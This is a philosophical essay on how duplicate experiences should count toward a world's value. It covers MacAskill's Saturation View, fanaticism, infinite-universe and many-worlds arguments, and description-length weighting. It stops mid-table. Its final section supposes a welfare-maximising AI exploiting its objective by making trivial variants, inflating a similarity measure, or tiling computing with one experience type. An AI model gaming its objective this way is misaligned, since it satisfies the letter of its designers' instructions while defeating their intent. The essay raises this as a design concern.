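MacAskill's escape also depends on an assumption he calls low-welfare confinement. It holds that barely good experiences, in any number and arrangement, can't make a world as valuable as the best possible world of better ones. In the toy model, barely good experiences light only the centre cell, so 10^100 of them are worth less than 1, while a single edge-type experience with a welfare of 10 is worth 3.75.

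This blocks the usual argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, which has two steps:

1. Start with a population of excellent lives. Make everyone slightly happier and add a great many lives barely worth living. This seems to be an improvement.
2. Give everyone the same welfare, slightly higher than the new average. This also seems to be an improvement, but it leaves everyone with a life barely worth living.

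*The Saturation View* accepts the first step if everyone's type stays the same. It rejects the second because levelling everyone down removes the types that never occur at low welfare.

However, MacAskill claims only that *some* population of excellent lives is better than every population of barely good ones, and if each experience can add only a tiny share of the total value available, that population has to be immense. Suppose one experience can add at most 10^−24 of the total, in line with his guess that a nearly perfect world would need trillions of trillions of different forms of experience. A billion wonderful experiences then add at most 10^−15 of it. If barely good experiences can together add even a trillionth, a large enough number of them would be better than the billion wonderful ones. Many people who object to the Repugnant Conclusion will object to that too.

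### Fanaticism

A theory is fanatical if, for any guaranteed good outcome and any probability *p*, however small, some outcome is so good that a chance *p* of getting it (and otherwise nothing) is better than the guarantee. If we rank gambles by their expected value, the linear and logarithmic rules are both fanatical. The logarithmic rule ranks a one-in-a-thousand chance of 2^1000 copies above one copy for certain. With trivial variants instead of exact copies, 1,001 are enough.

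A theory with a maximum value can't be fanatical in this way. If *B* is the guaranteed outcome, *V*max is the upper limit on value, and *p* is the gamble's chance of success, the guarantee is better whenever *p* is less than *V*(*B*)/*V*max. In the toy model, a guaranteed world worth 7.05 is better than any gamble with less than a 78% chance of success, however large the prize.

A well-known argument leads to fanaticism by small steps. Someone offers to replace a guaranteed outcome with a 99.9% chance of ten times as much welfare. That seems like a good trade. They then offer the same trade repeatedly. After 50,000 trades, the prize is 10^50,000 times as large, but the chance of winning it is about 2 in 10^22. If each trade is an improvement, it is hard to say where to stop.

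The toy model gives a definite answer. Start with the 36 units spread over eight types and multiply the welfare by ten at each trade:

| Trades accepted | Chance of winning | Value if won | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 7.052 | 7.052 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 8.753 | 8.744 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 8.975 | 8.957 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 8.997 | 8.970 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 9.000 | 8.964 |

The fourth trade makes things worse, because by then extra welfare adds almost nothing while the risk of losing everything is still 0.1%. MacAskill considers this a principled place to stop because the space is nearly full. He prefers this approach to theories that ignore small probabilities because it keeps the standard axioms of expected utility.

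The ceiling has a drawback, though. Another commenter in Forethought's newsletter imagines a world where many people have already had blissful lives of a certain kind and nobody has ever eaten an M&M or anything like it. In that world, giving one person an M&M could be better than giving that same kind of bliss to infinitely many people whose lives are not worth living.

The toy model confirms this. If the left-hand edge type already has 36,000 units of welfare, unlimited further bliss of that type can add at most 0.001 to the world's value. A new pleasure of the right-hand edge type adds about 0.005, even with a welfare of only 0.01.

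MacAskill defends the view by arguing that such cases arise only at astronomical numbers. He compares total utilitarianism to Newtonian mechanics, which is accurate in normal conditions and fails in extreme ones. In the forum discussion of *The Saturation View*, Tobias Häberli replies that the Repugnant Conclusion also needs astronomical numbers, so if it counts against total utilitarianism, cases like the M&M should count against the Saturation View. His reply seems right, and it leaves us comparing two sets of implausible results about populations too large to imagine.

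### Do barely good experiences fill little of the space?

MacAskill defends low-welfare confinement in two ways. First, he treats the space of types as part of the ethical theory. The space is supposed to represent only variety worth having, and we identify that variety by consulting our considered judgments, including our dislike of the Repugnant Conclusion. Second, he says that a future containing only barely good experiences would seem a terrible loss because nothing in it would be truly wonderful.

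Paolo Lammens, commenting on *The Saturation View*, calls the assumption an ad hoc patch. He finds it just as plausible that barely good lives could take more forms than excellent ones. If the distances describe what we value, as MacAskill's first defence allows, Lammens can't refute those distances by pointing to facts about experience. But the defence relies on the Repugnant Conclusion's repugnance to justify the assumption that avoids it, so the theory doesn't explain what is wrong with the conclusion.

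The second defence relies on ordinary similarity. MacAskill argues that barely good experiences should occupy a tiny share of the possible variety, because the range of barely positive welfare is tiny compared with the range above it. That would follow if welfare were one of the dimensions of the space, but he has excluded welfare from types. If every type could occur in a faint, barely pleasant form, barely good experiences would cover the whole space.

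He therefore needs his other claim, that some types of experience have no faint form. Riding a bicycle can be almost neutral, he says, but creative insight, orgasm and the appreciation of the sublime cannot. These examples are plausible, but they don't show that such types make up most of the space. Insight may have a faint form too, such as solving an easy crossword clue. There are also countless mild tastes, smells, textures and idle thoughts, which may be no less varied than ecstasies.

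Giving barely good experiences a short reach won't confine them either. If they can occur anywhere in the space, enough of them will cover all of it, however small an area each one covers. So the formal version of the theory needs either a further limit on how widely they can be scattered or low caps on the regions they reach.

Intuitions about varied but modest lives are also mixed. Kent suggests that lives barely worth living might all be drab in the same way, in which case discounting similar lives would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without any special assumption. MacAskill notes that Parfit's example was a world of people who eat potatoes and listen to Muzak. But *Population ethics and the value of variety* says that adding many barely good lives no longer seems such a bad trade if they are all interestingly different. Someone who shares that reaction found the monotony repugnant, and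 so has no need to confine low welfare.

The assumption fails more clearly for whole lives. A commenter in Forethought's newsletter describes what Parfit called rollercoaster lives, in which great joys and great pains almost cancel out. These lives are barely worth living overall but can contain every kind of wonderful experience. In the toy model, if their joys cover all the outer types and their pains are all of one corner type, the value of a huge population of them approaches 9 − 4 = 5. A monoculture of excellent experiences of one corner type can't reach 4.

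MacAskill mostly accepts this version of the conclusion, which he doesn't find repugnant. He could avoid it by making whole lives the basic units and denying that rollercoaster lives are varied in the relevant sense. But then the theory would favour helping people with very unusual lives over people with common ones, even when the people with common lives were worse off and would gain more.

### Who draws the map?

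To apply the Saturation View, somebody has to decide which types exist, how far apart they are, how much space they occupy and how much value each region can hold. By default, MacAskill treats these choices as mathematical structures that "generate the axiology we want" (an axiology ranks outcomes from better to worse). He leaves open whether an independent notion of similarity could replace them.

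*Optimization and its Discontents*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds technologists, objects that a theorist who draws the map and adjusts it to fit their own intuitions will get the results they want. The essay draws on John Stuart Mill, who thought people learn through "experiments in living" which lives are worth living. If Mill is right, nobody can draw the map in advance, because the people who would discover what belongs on it haven't lived yet.

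Adjusting a theory to fit considered judgments is normal in ethics. Total utilitarians do it when they decide what counts as welfare and where a life becomes worth living. But the Saturation View has more to adjust. Its distances, reach, falloff, saturation and caps can all be chosen freely, so it can fit a wide range of judgments about populations, and its success in avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is weak evidence that it is true. The evidence would be stronger if someone fixed the distances first, perhaps by asking many people how similar various experiences are, and the view still gave plausible answers.

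These choices greatly affect the results. In the toy model, 36 units of welfare are worth 5.14 in an edge type but only 3.6 in a corner type, because a corner touches fewer cells. A commenter in Forethought's newsletter raises a similar issue about scale by imagining a life that includes friendship, romance, sport, scholarship and art. On a coarse map, this one life covers most of what matters, so little is lost by copying it endlessly. On a fine map, it leaves out the life of an ascetic devoted entirely to one narrow kind of painting, and permutations start to count as valuable for their own sake.

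The caps matter as much as the distances. In his replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says that a joyful and very diverse future could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all its lives were recognisably human, with no alien or AI-like experiences. That claim depends on giving the regions of non-human experience large caps, and we know almost nothing about what those experiences would be like.

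Kent sees a danger in measuring the distance between lives. An AI told to discount similar lives would need a definition of "similar," and any numerical definition would make it logically possible for some groups of existing people to count for less because they resemble one another. He quotes the song "Little Boxes," which mocks doctors, lawyers and executives for all coming out the same, and warns that such judgments could become coded attempts to dehumanise disfavoured groups. As a safeguard, he suggests treating the distance between any two humans alive today as infinite for practical purposes.

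That protects people now, but Kent doubts that it settles the matter. He asks whether one worker ant's life is really so different from another's, or one cow's from another's. And if a finite number of small regions can cover the space of possible lives, a large enough population must contain two lives in the same region, so similarity would matter even among humans.

### Measures of diversity in ecology

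Ecologists have had to solve a related problem. A forest with ten species of beetle is less diverse than one with a beetle, a fern, an owl and seven other very different species, although a simple count gives ten for both. Leinster and Cobbold published a family of measures in 2012 that takes similarity into account. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) applies it to the places that appear in AI-generated images and gives the formula as

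*D* = (sum over *i* of *pᵢ* × (sum over *j* of *zᵢⱼ* *pⱼ*)^(*q* − 1))^(1/(1 − *q*))

Here *pᵢ* is species *i*'s share of the community, and *zᵢⱼ* is the similarity of species *i* and *j*, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). *q* controls how much rare species count, and can't be 1 in this version of the formula. The result is an effective number of species.

For two equally common species, the formula reduces to 2/(1 + *z*) for any *q*. Two completely different species count as 2 and two identical ones as 1. If we treat two gardens with slightly different flowers as species with a similarity of 0.99, they count as about 1.005, so the measure has no one-bit problem. If every *z* between different species is 0, we get an older family of measures called Hill numbers, which *Spread* (2012) describes as treating all species as infinitely far apart. Rules that discount only exact copies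 make the same assumption about experiences that differ at all.

But a measure of diversity isn't a measure of how good a world is. It ignores welfare, and because it uses proportions, it doesn't change if we double the population of every species. It can even fall when we add something good. A world with one garden experience and one completely different seaside experience has a diversity of 2 (with *q* = 2). Adding eight more runs of the garden experience lowers that to about 1.22. On the Saturation View, adding a happy experience never makes a world worse.

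Ecologists also have to choose how to measure similarity. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) lists several options, including genetic similarity, the proportion of evolutionary history two species share, and their positions in a taxonomic tree. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) converts a distance *δ* into a similarity with the formula *z* = *e*^(−*δ*), but someone still has to choose *δ*. These options can rank the same forests differently, though biologists can collect the information each one needs without first deciding which forest they want to rank highest. MacAskill has not yet proposed a comparable way to measure the distance between two experiences.

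## Infinite universes, many worlds and probability

The two garden computers give *n* = 2 only if nobody else anywhere ever runs the same program. If space is infinite, *n* may be infinite for the garden experience and for every other type of experience, including those we hope to create or are trying to prevent.

Schwitzgebel argues that an infinite universe is plausible. Telescopes reach about 46.5 billion light years, and it would be a strange coincidence if everything stopped there. An edge would also require new physical laws for particles that approach it. Space could instead curve back on itself like the surface of a sphere, but the part we can see looks flat. None of this proves that space is infinite. But if it is, Bostrom points out that random physical processes have some chance of producing a human brain in any given state, so every such state will almost certainly occur somewhere,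 whatever we do.

### Bostrom's two arguments

Bostrom's first argument from an infinite universe concerns ethics. Every possible human experience already exists in such a universe, so if identical brains share one experience, no act can add an experience or take one away. Torturing somebody would cause no pain that the universe didn't already contain. Bostrom finds it much more plausible that we can influence what experiences there are, so he rejects Unification.

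Bostrom argues from what ethics needs to a conclusion about how many experiences two brains have. This may seem odd, but he answers that everyone agrees on the physical facts, and the question would look merely verbal if it had no consequences for ethics or for learning about the world. Someone who thinks there is a plain fact about the number of streams of experience will find the argument weaker.

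Like the case of the copied pain, the argument counts equally against the indicator rule when that rule is treated as a judgment of value. But accepting Duplication doesn't fully solve the problem. If there are infinitely many pains, there are still infinitely many after we cause another. Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* explains why this differs from the problem of a very large world. In a large finite world, the suffering we prevent may be a tiny fraction of the total, but we can reply that the absolute amount is what matters. That reply fails when the total is infinite.

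His second argument is about evidence. Astronomers measure the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the early universe, at about 2.7 K. In a universe that contains every possible observation, some observers get a reading of 3.1 K even if 2.7 K is correct. Suppose one reading in a million is wrong in this way. If the temperature is 2.7 K, there are 999,999 readings of 2.7 K for every reading of 3.1 K, and if it is 3.1 K, the proportions are reversed. A reading of 2.7 K is therefore strong evidence for 2.7 K. Under Unification, however, each exact experience of a reading occurs once whichever temperature is correct, so our reading is not evidence for either temperature.

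Bostrom argues that a reading would not be evidence about the actual temperature even if there were more distinct ways of experiencing a reading of 2.7 K than of 3.1 K. The number of possible ways is the same whatever that temperature is, and a frequency is evidence only if it depends on which theory is true.

This is a good reason to count copies when we weigh evidence, but it doesn't show how much copies are worth. The evidence depends only on proportions. Doubling every experience in a finite universe would still leave 999,999 correct readings for every mistaken one, but total welfare would double under the linear rule, rise by less under the logarithmic rule and stay the same under the indicator rule. A scientist can consistently count every copy when estimating the temperature and give repeats no value when deciding what to create.

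### When every type already exists

The table shows the value that one more copy adds, in units of *v*. For the saturating rule, it uses *g*(*n*) = 2*n*/(*n* + 1), which equals 1 for one copy and approaches 2 as *n* grows.

| Existing copies | Linear | Logarithmic | Saturating | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.585 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 10^12 | 1 | 1.4 × 10^−12 | 2 × 10^−24 | 0 |
| Infinitely many | Total stays infinite | Total stays infinite | 0 | 0 |

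As with large background populations, the indicator rule ranks all acts equally once every type exists, even running the garden program and running one that produces agony. The saturating rule does the same when there are infinitely many copies. *The Saturation View* can still rank some infinite worlds. If a world contains infinitely many copies of one life, adding a few very different lives improves it. But if every region of the space of experiences is already full, adding happy lives makes no difference, and MacAskill admits that this "may well be the world we live in."

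The linear rule counts each copy at full value, but the sum of those values isn't always defined. Schwitzgebel compares giving money to a good charity with burning the money to set fire to the house of a neighbour with an annoying dog. He argues that the effects of either act spread through an endless future and eventually cause infinite good and infinite bad. Each act's total value is then infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. If good outweighs bad in the long run, both totals are infinite, and by the linear rule burning down the house is as good as giving to charity.

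Schwitzgebel notes that even a 0.01% credence in an infinite universe makes expected totals infinite or undefined. Under the indicator rule, the infinite possibility cancels out when comparing acts, as long as all the types together have a finite value. Tim Chan, in *What if exact copies don’t matter but future experiences still do?*, puts the chance that we live in a world small enough to lack some types at 30%. At that probability, creating an experience that would add 10 units in a small world and nothing in a large one has an expected value of 3. Someone unsure of the universe's size would therefore rank acts as if it were small.

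That weakens Bostrom's first argument, because few people are certain that every experience already exists. But the indicator rule still has a strange result, since its followers would help a person in pain only because the universe might be too small to contain the same pain elsewhere.

Schwitzgebel's own solution is to stop adding up consequences over the whole universe, either by discounting distant effects or by ignoring them. He concedes that no version is likely to be elegant. The indicator rule could then guide action again, since we could count types only within some region around us. But if a run in the next building makes ours worthless, it is hard to see why a run beyond the range of our telescopes shouldn't make it worthless too.

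### Hyperreal totals

Ordinary arithmetic gives infinitely many people at welfare 1 the same total as infinitely many at welfare 2. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, avoids this with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. To value an endless series of experiences, we write down the running total after each one. A series of ones gives 1, 2, 3 and so on, which represents an infinite number Ord calls ω. A series of twos gives 2, 4, 6 and so on, which is 2ω. If we replace the first 1 in the series of ones with a zero, the running totals are 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is ω − 1. Losing one experience worth 1 out of infinitely many therefore lowers the total by exactly 1.

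We can apply the same idea to *g*. If ω copies of the garden experience exist, one more adds:

- 1 under the linear rule
- about 1.44/ω under the logarithmic rule
- about 2/ω² under the saturating rule
- 0 under the indicator rule.

The middle two values are infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Hyperreals restore the full value of a copy under the linear rule, break ties under the logarithmic and saturating rules, and don't change the result under the indicator rule. MacAskill leans toward using them as tie-breakers in his theory. But a tie-breaker has very little influence, since even a one-in-10^30 chance of creating a valuable type that is missing from the universe would outweigh any finite number of further copies.

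Ord's method also leaves some totals indeterminate. The series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … has running totals of 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. We need an ultrafilter, a rule for which sets of positions in the sequence settle comparisons, to decide which hyperreal number the total is. The total is ω/2 + 1/2 if the odd positions settle them and −ω/2 if the even positions do. Ord accepts only the claims that hold on every ultrafilter. So we can't say whether a world with these values is good or bad, but adding 7 to one of them makes the world better by exactly 7 on every ultrafilter.

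So the method can compare acts whose effects differ by a finite amount, even in a world whose value is indeterminate. If Schwitzgebel is right that the effects of our acts spread forever, few real choices meet that condition. Another problem is that Ord adds up welfare inside a sphere that grows from a central point, though he acknowledges that physics gives the universe no special centre. MacAskill objects that on such a view we could add enormous suffering and still improve the world by moving all the planets slightly closer together.

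### Repetition and what comes next

Schwitzgebel nevertheless hopes that the universe repeats itself forever. He imagines a goldfish that remembers only the last thirty seconds and takes two minutes to swim around a ring-shaped pool. It has exactly the same experiences on every lap, but everything it meets seems new. Schwitzgebel says that if we stopped the fish and explained its situation, it would still want to see what was around the next bend, and that stopping it would harm it even after a vast number of laps.

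This is persuasive about what is good for the fish. But as with the repeated afternoon, a defender of the indicator rule can accept it and still deny that another lap makes the world better.

Chan suggests a way to ignore the number of copies and still care about what comes next. The idea uses a network in which each point is a type of momentary experience. Arrows lead from each type to those that can follow it, and a number on each arrow shows how often that happens. We can't change how good a moment is for those already having it, but we may be able to change what it leads to. Suppose a certain moment of fear leads to relief in 60% of cases and to pain in 40%. Doubling the universe doesn't change these percentages. Raising the percentage that leads to relief to 70% is an improvement, even if infinitely many cases of both relief and pain already exist.

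But one act of kindness changes only one case, so if the same moment of fear occurs infinitely often, the percentages stay the same. To change them, you would have to treat your choice as one that all your copies make too. David Matolcsi does this in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, where he evaluates a choice by the consequences of every decision, anywhere, that is logically correlated with it. Chan's proposal seems to need something similar.

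Chan is still working out how to turn the idea into a formula. One suggestion, for sequences that end, is to value each type by its own welfare plus the expected value of what follows, then sum these values, counting each type once. The total then depends heavily on the order of experiences. For example, a sequence might have three moments, one worth 3 and two worth 0. If the good moment comes first, the three types are worth 3, 0 and 0, for a total of 3. If it comes last, all three are worth 3, because the first two lead to it, and the total is 9.

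The formula also values repeated laps differently from simultaneous copies. Suppose the goldfish swims 1,000 identical laps and then dies. If we treat a whole lap as one type worth 1, a lap is followed by another in 999 cases out of 1,000 and by nothing in the remaining case. Its value *V* is therefore 1 + 0.999*V*, so *V* = 1,000. If a thousand identical fish each swim one lap and die, *V* is 1. This difference is as large as the one between the linear rule and the indicator rule, though Kent saw no reason to value successive runs differently from simultaneous ones.

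### Many worlds

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probability of each possible result of a measurement. According to the many-worlds interpretation, all the possible results occur, each in its own branch of reality with its own version of the experimenter. Each branch has a weight in the theory, and under the Born rule, the probability of seeing a result is the weight of its branch.

Suppose Alice measures a particle, and the result 0 has a weight of 2/3 and the result 1 a weight of 1/3. One version of her sees each result, so counting versions would make the two equally likely. After 300 such measurements there would be 2^300 versions of her, most of whom would have seen about 150 zeros. The Born rule, which experiments confirm, predicts about 200. A commenter on *PSA*, a forum post about how to weigh possible worlds, adds that the two weights might not even be in a simple ratio,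 so we can't always explain them by supposing there are more worlds of one kind than another.

Defenders of many worlds therefore need another explanation of why Alice should use the weights as probabilities. The forum post *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* argues that anyone who thinks the number of copies of a conscious state is not well defined cannot use two of the most appealing explanations.

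Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll consider the period after the measurement but before Alice learns the result, when there are two Alices in the same conscious state. Each can wonder which branch she is in, and they argue that the only reasonable probability for her to give each branch is its weight. But their argument assumes that the question "Which copy am I?" has a meaning, and it has none if the number of copies is meaningless.

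David Deutsch's explanation is based on rational choice. The post restates it for twelve computers that are having the same experience and are about to receive rewards:

1. Six computers will receive *x* and six will receive *y*. Assume that adding the same amount to every reward adds that amount to the value of the prospect, that reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of its value, and that swapping the groups changes nothing. It follows that the prospect is worth (*x* + *y*)/2.
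2. Similar reasoning shows that with three groups of four, the prospect is worth the average of the three rewards.
3. Now suppose eight will receive *x* and four will receive *y*. Add a bet in which four of the eight gain *z* and the other four lose *z*. The bet is worth nothing, by step 1, so it doesn't change the value. But it produces three groups of four, which receive *x* + *z*, *x* − *z* and *y*. The average is 2*x*/3 + *y*/3.

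Rewarding eight of the twelve is therefore worth 2/3 of the reward, while rewarding six is worth 1/2. Someone who ignores copies must value the two options equally, provided that those who receive the reward stay identical. So they must reject the argument for computers, and it would be strange for them to accept it for branches.

This conflict affects Unification and the view that copies can't be counted, but not the indicator rule as a judgment of value. Someone who accepts that there are twelve experiences can prefer the eight-computer prospect for their own sake, because they are more likely to be among those rewarded, and still believe that the repeated rewards add nothing to the value of the world. The post considers whether physics experiments refute the view that copies don't count. They would only if we already knew that many worlds is true and that no other explanation of the Born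 rule will work. The post still allows that both views might be true.

Many worlds causes a different problem for the indicator rule. A commenter on the post suggests filling a computer's memory with random data from a quantum source and running the result as a program. Every program that fits on the computer then runs in some branch, so every experience that such a program could produce may already exist even if space is finite. This argument persuaded the author, who had doubted that many worlds makes reality this large.

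If we count types across all branches, the indicator rule also ignores how likely an outcome is. Suppose one operation has a 50% chance of causing a painful complication, another has a 1% chance, and quantum events decide the outcome. The pain occurs in some branch either way, so the operations are equally bad under the rule.

An extreme example is quantum suicide, a thought experiment in which a device kills its subject unless a quantum measurement has a particular result. According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, some supporters of many worlds, such as Max Tegmark, think the subject should expect to survive, because there is nothing to experience in the branches where the subject dies. Others, including Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace, think many worlds gives us no more reason to expect survival than a single world governed by chance would. *Ethics in Many Worlds*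 asks whether we should then play Russian roulette with such a device for even the smallest incentive.

After ten rounds at even odds, the branches in which the player is alive have 1/1,024 of the original weight. If value is proportional to weight, almost all of the player's future welfare is lost. Under the indicator rule applied across branches, none of that welfare is lost because each future experience still occurs somewhere, and the main loss is the grief of people in the other branches. To apply the logarithmic rule, we would first have to decide how much weight is equivalent to one copy.

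The indicator rule gives the same result even if Carroll is right. A player could be almost certain of dying, and the rule would still imply that the world loses none of the player's future welfare. This is a strong reason not to apply the rule across branches.

### From probabilities to numbers of copies

*(I am confused about) Non-linear utilitarian scaling* uses a similar idea to argue against any discount for copies. Its example is a bet in which you win a dollar in 99 of 100 parallel worlds and lose a dollar in the other. The bet looks excellent, but if the 99 winners are identical and count only once, the single gain cancels the single loss and the bet is worthless.

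You might reply that the winners are not identical, since each could see a different number on a hundred-sided die. The author answers by locking the die in a box, which makes the winners more alike the sturdier it is.

The author concludes that we must give up one of three things: expected value, the equivalence of probability and number, or the discount for copies. The argument for treating probability and number as equivalent rests on the law of large numbers, under which the proportion of wins almost certainly approaches the probability of winning if we repeat a bet many times independently. The law doesn't imply that a single bet with a 99% chance of success creates 99 winners, and it doesn't determine how to value winners who do exist.

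In an ordinary bet there is only one person, who either wins or loses. To find the expected value, we calculate the value of each possible world, including any discount for copies inside it, and only then multiply by that world's probability. The number of copies affects *g*(*n*), while the probability stays outside it. If a win is an experience worth 1 and a loss is one worth −1, the results are:

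| | Linear | Logarithmic | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with a 99% chance of winning | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 100 real people, of whom 99 win | 98 | 5.64 | 0 |

Expected value therefore works normally with any of the rules. Dai's gamble relied on the same distinction between probability and number of copies, since the 1% chance of success multiplied the value of the hundred copies.

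The objection is stronger if the parallel worlds are real, as they are on the many-worlds interpretation. We could then apply *g* separately within each branch and multiply the result by the branch's weight. That would make the bet worth 0.98 again and preserve the difference between a safe operation and a dangerous one. But we would then have to explain why a copy in another galaxy reduces the value of an experience while a copy in another branch doesn't. The best explanation is that branch weights function as probabilities, which Sebens, Carroll and Deutsch tried to show.

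### Weighting by description length

If both correct and mistaken readings of the background radiation occur infinitely often, we need a way to say that the correct ones are more common. One option is to count both kinds within a large region. Another is to weight every experience so that the weights have a finite total.

*UD + ASSA* (Finney 2005), a message to an online discussion group, combined two ideas to do this. The first, the universal distribution, weights a pattern of information by the probability that a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, will output it when fed random bits. The chance of feeding in a particular program of *L* bits is 1/2^*L*, so patterns with short programs have the most weight. The second, the absolute self-selection assumption, is that you should regard your present moment of experience as a random selection from all such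 moments. Under the combination, known as UDASSA, moments with greater weight are more likely to be yours.

*Summary of UDASSA* suggests that the programs for moments like ours have two main parts, one that generates a universe and one that finds the observer in it. If describing the universe took 500 bits and locating the observer took 200, the program would contribute a weight of 1/2^700. Exact copies add weight because each one gives the machine another way to output the same pattern.

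To use this as a theory of value, we can multiply the welfare of each experience by its weight. Two garden runs that are equally easy to locate are then worth twice as much as one, as they are under the linear rule. But if the second takes ten more bits to locate, it adds only 1/1,024 as much value as the first.

In an endless row of copies, later copies have longer addresses. One simple code for whole numbers uses about 2 × log2(*k*) bits for the number *k*, so the *k*th copy has about 1/*k*² of the first copy's weight. The thousandth copy adds a millionth as much as the first, and the whole row adds up to about 1.64 times the first copy's weight. The total is limited, as it is under a saturating rule, but here later copies have less weight because their addresses are longer, not because other copies exist. Destroying the first copy would therefore not normally make the second more valuable.

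The weights are hard to justify morally. *PSA* objects that a simplicity prior like this one seems to imply caring more about people who are easier to find, and that the results depend partly on which Turing machine we choose. Matolcsi thinks any formal weighting is open to manipulation, for example through an "obelisk-race" in which civilisations compete to build the biggest monument so that a short description will pick them out.

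Matolcsi would rather choose the weights by moral judgment and limit how much each part of the weighting can contribute. For example, someone might give 2% of their total concern to a weighting spread over all of space and time. Filling a larger share of the universe with joy would then achieve more of that 2%, but learning that space contains a hundred times as many stars wouldn't raise the limit. This avoids infinite totals, but it doesn't settle whether two garden runs deserve twice the weight of one, because a person has to judge that when choosing the weights.

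## What a welfare-maximising system would build under each rule

Suppose someone writes a version of *g* into a machine's objective, and the machine has to decide what to run on its computers. Its decision depends heavily on which version was chosen, as an invented example shows. The machine can produce three types of experience, worth 10, 6 and 4 units per copy. Each copy uses one unit of computing, the machine has 97 units of computing available, and no copies exist anywhere else.

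| | Copies worth 10 | Copies worth 6 | Copies worth 4 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97 | 0 | 0 | 970 |
| Logarithmic | 49 | 29 | 19 | 103 |
| Indicator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20, with 94 units unspent |

Under the linear rule, a unit of computing adds 10 if the system uses it on the best type and at most 6 if it uses it on any other, however many copies already exist. The system therefore puts all its computing into the type with the highest value per unit. This outcome is usually called "tiling the universe with hedonium", where hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. A commenter in Forethought's newsletter asks whether several ways of living might tie for first place. If they did, any mixture of them would be equally good, but a type that added 9.999 per unit would still get no computing.

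Under the logarithmic rule, the system shifts computing between types until one more copy of any type would add about the same value. The next copy adds an amount roughly proportional to *v*/(*n* + 1), so *n* + 1 has to be proportional to *v*. That gives 49, 29 and 19 copies. If some types need more computing per copy than others, the system equalises the value added per unit of computing. Spending all 97 units on the best type would yield only 66. An even split would yield 101, so the exact proportions hardly matter as long as the system makes all three types. The system would make one copy of even a fourth type worth 0.3, because the 49th copy of the best type adds only 0.29.

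Under the indicator rule, one copy of each type is enough. The other 94 units are useful only for finding and running types that don't exist yet, and any such type adds welfare if its value is positive.

All three systems might therefore spend resources on research, but they would look for different things. The linear system would look for one better experience to copy. It would give up 8 of its 97 units to discover a type worth 11, since 89 × 11 is 979. The logarithmic system would gain more from new types than from new computers. Doubling its budget would raise its best total from 103 to 123, while discovering another type worth 10 would raise it to 142.

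Uncertainty doesn't give the linear system a reason to run a variety of programs. Suppose the system assigns one program a 51% chance of producing an experience worth 10 and another a 49% chance, and either produces no experience if it fails. To maximise expected value, it runs only the first program and accepts a 49% chance of filling every computer with something that feels nothing. It will hedge by running both only if its designers have made it averse to risk or made it discount copies.

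### Getting around the discount with trivial variants

These results assume that the system can't alter the experiences. If it can make 97 slightly different versions of the best one, each still worth 10, every version is a new type and the total is 970 under all three rules, so the system would again build what is effectively a monoculture.

This is the one-bit problem again. Under the logarithmic rule, the variants this budget allows are worth more than nine times as much as the best mixture of the original three types. The system would choose the variants even if the alterations damaged the experiences so badly that each was worth 1.07 instead of 10, because 97 of them would still score slightly higher than the mixture.

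The loophole is just as large if welfare consists of satisfied desires. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind could have a trivially satisfied desire, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. A system that counted each type of satisfied desire once could make a second mind that wanted at least fifteen stars to exist, a third that wanted at least sixteen, and so on up to the actual number of stars.

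Inequality can also create variants. In a comment on *The Saturation View*, a reader called Vitalik imagines a billion people with equal, medium-good lives and worries that, under the theory, any extra resources should go to one or a few of them, because the world has no wealthy tycoons yet. MacAskill replies that his types leave out welfare, so making somebody richer adds variety only if it changes their life in some other way.

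The logarithmic and indicator rules lack this protection, because how good an experience feels is part of its type. Under the logarithmic rule, a hundred identical lives worth 5 each total 33. Sharing another 100 units of welfare equally among them raises the total to 40, but sharing those units slightly unequally, so that no two lives are exactly alike, raises it to 600 instead.

Similarity discounting removes almost all of the reward for these small changes. On the ecologists' measure of diversity, 97 equally common variants with a similarity of 0.99 count as 1.01 types. If each type is worth 10, the variants are worth 10.1 in total, instead of the 970 they would be worth if counted separately. But the system can still gain by lowering the similarity score. The same 97 experiences would be worth about 20 at a similarity of 0.5, about 92 at 0.1, and the full 970 at zero.

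Kent says an AI would need a numerical measure of similarity, but the AI can also optimise that measure. If the measure compares pixels, a mirror image of the garden will differ from the original almost everywhere, although the person in it would feel much the same. If the measure compares a mind's internal states, the system could give each copy a different faint background thought. In both cases, it would be following its instructions correctly. To catch the problem in advance, designers would have to check whether the easiest ways to increase the measured difference produce differences that anybody cares about.

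The Saturation View avoids the one-bit problem, but a system maximising it would still make a great many copies. By default, the view discounts copies only when their number is astronomical, so with 97 units the system would do the same as the linear system.

The system would nearly fill one region of the space of experiences before moving to the next. Because similar types of experience cover nearly the same region, it would have little reason to vary the experiences within a region and could repeat whichever took the fewest resources to produce. With trillions of trillions of regions, the result would be far more varied than hedonium, but each region might be as repetitive as the world MacAskill wants to avoid.

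### Fewer and stronger experiences

The system can also get around the discount by making each experience more intense, since the formula *v* × *g*(*n*) puts no limit on *v*. With 49 copies of an experience, doubling the number of copies raises their total value by only 17% under the logarithmic rule, while making each copy twice as good doubles the total.

Whether the system can exploit this depends on how the resources a mind needs grow with its capacity for welfare. According to Shulman and Bostrom, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most total welfare if welfare grows more slowly than resources, and a few giant minds would if it grows faster. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds of human size turned out to be the most efficient.

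Their reasoning adds up welfare linearly. Discounting copies shifts the balance toward giant minds. The table illustrates this with four ways to divide 10,000 units of resources, assuming that a mind's welfare is the square root of the resources it uses and that all minds of the same size are copies.

| Minds built | Welfare of each | Linear | Logarithmic | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
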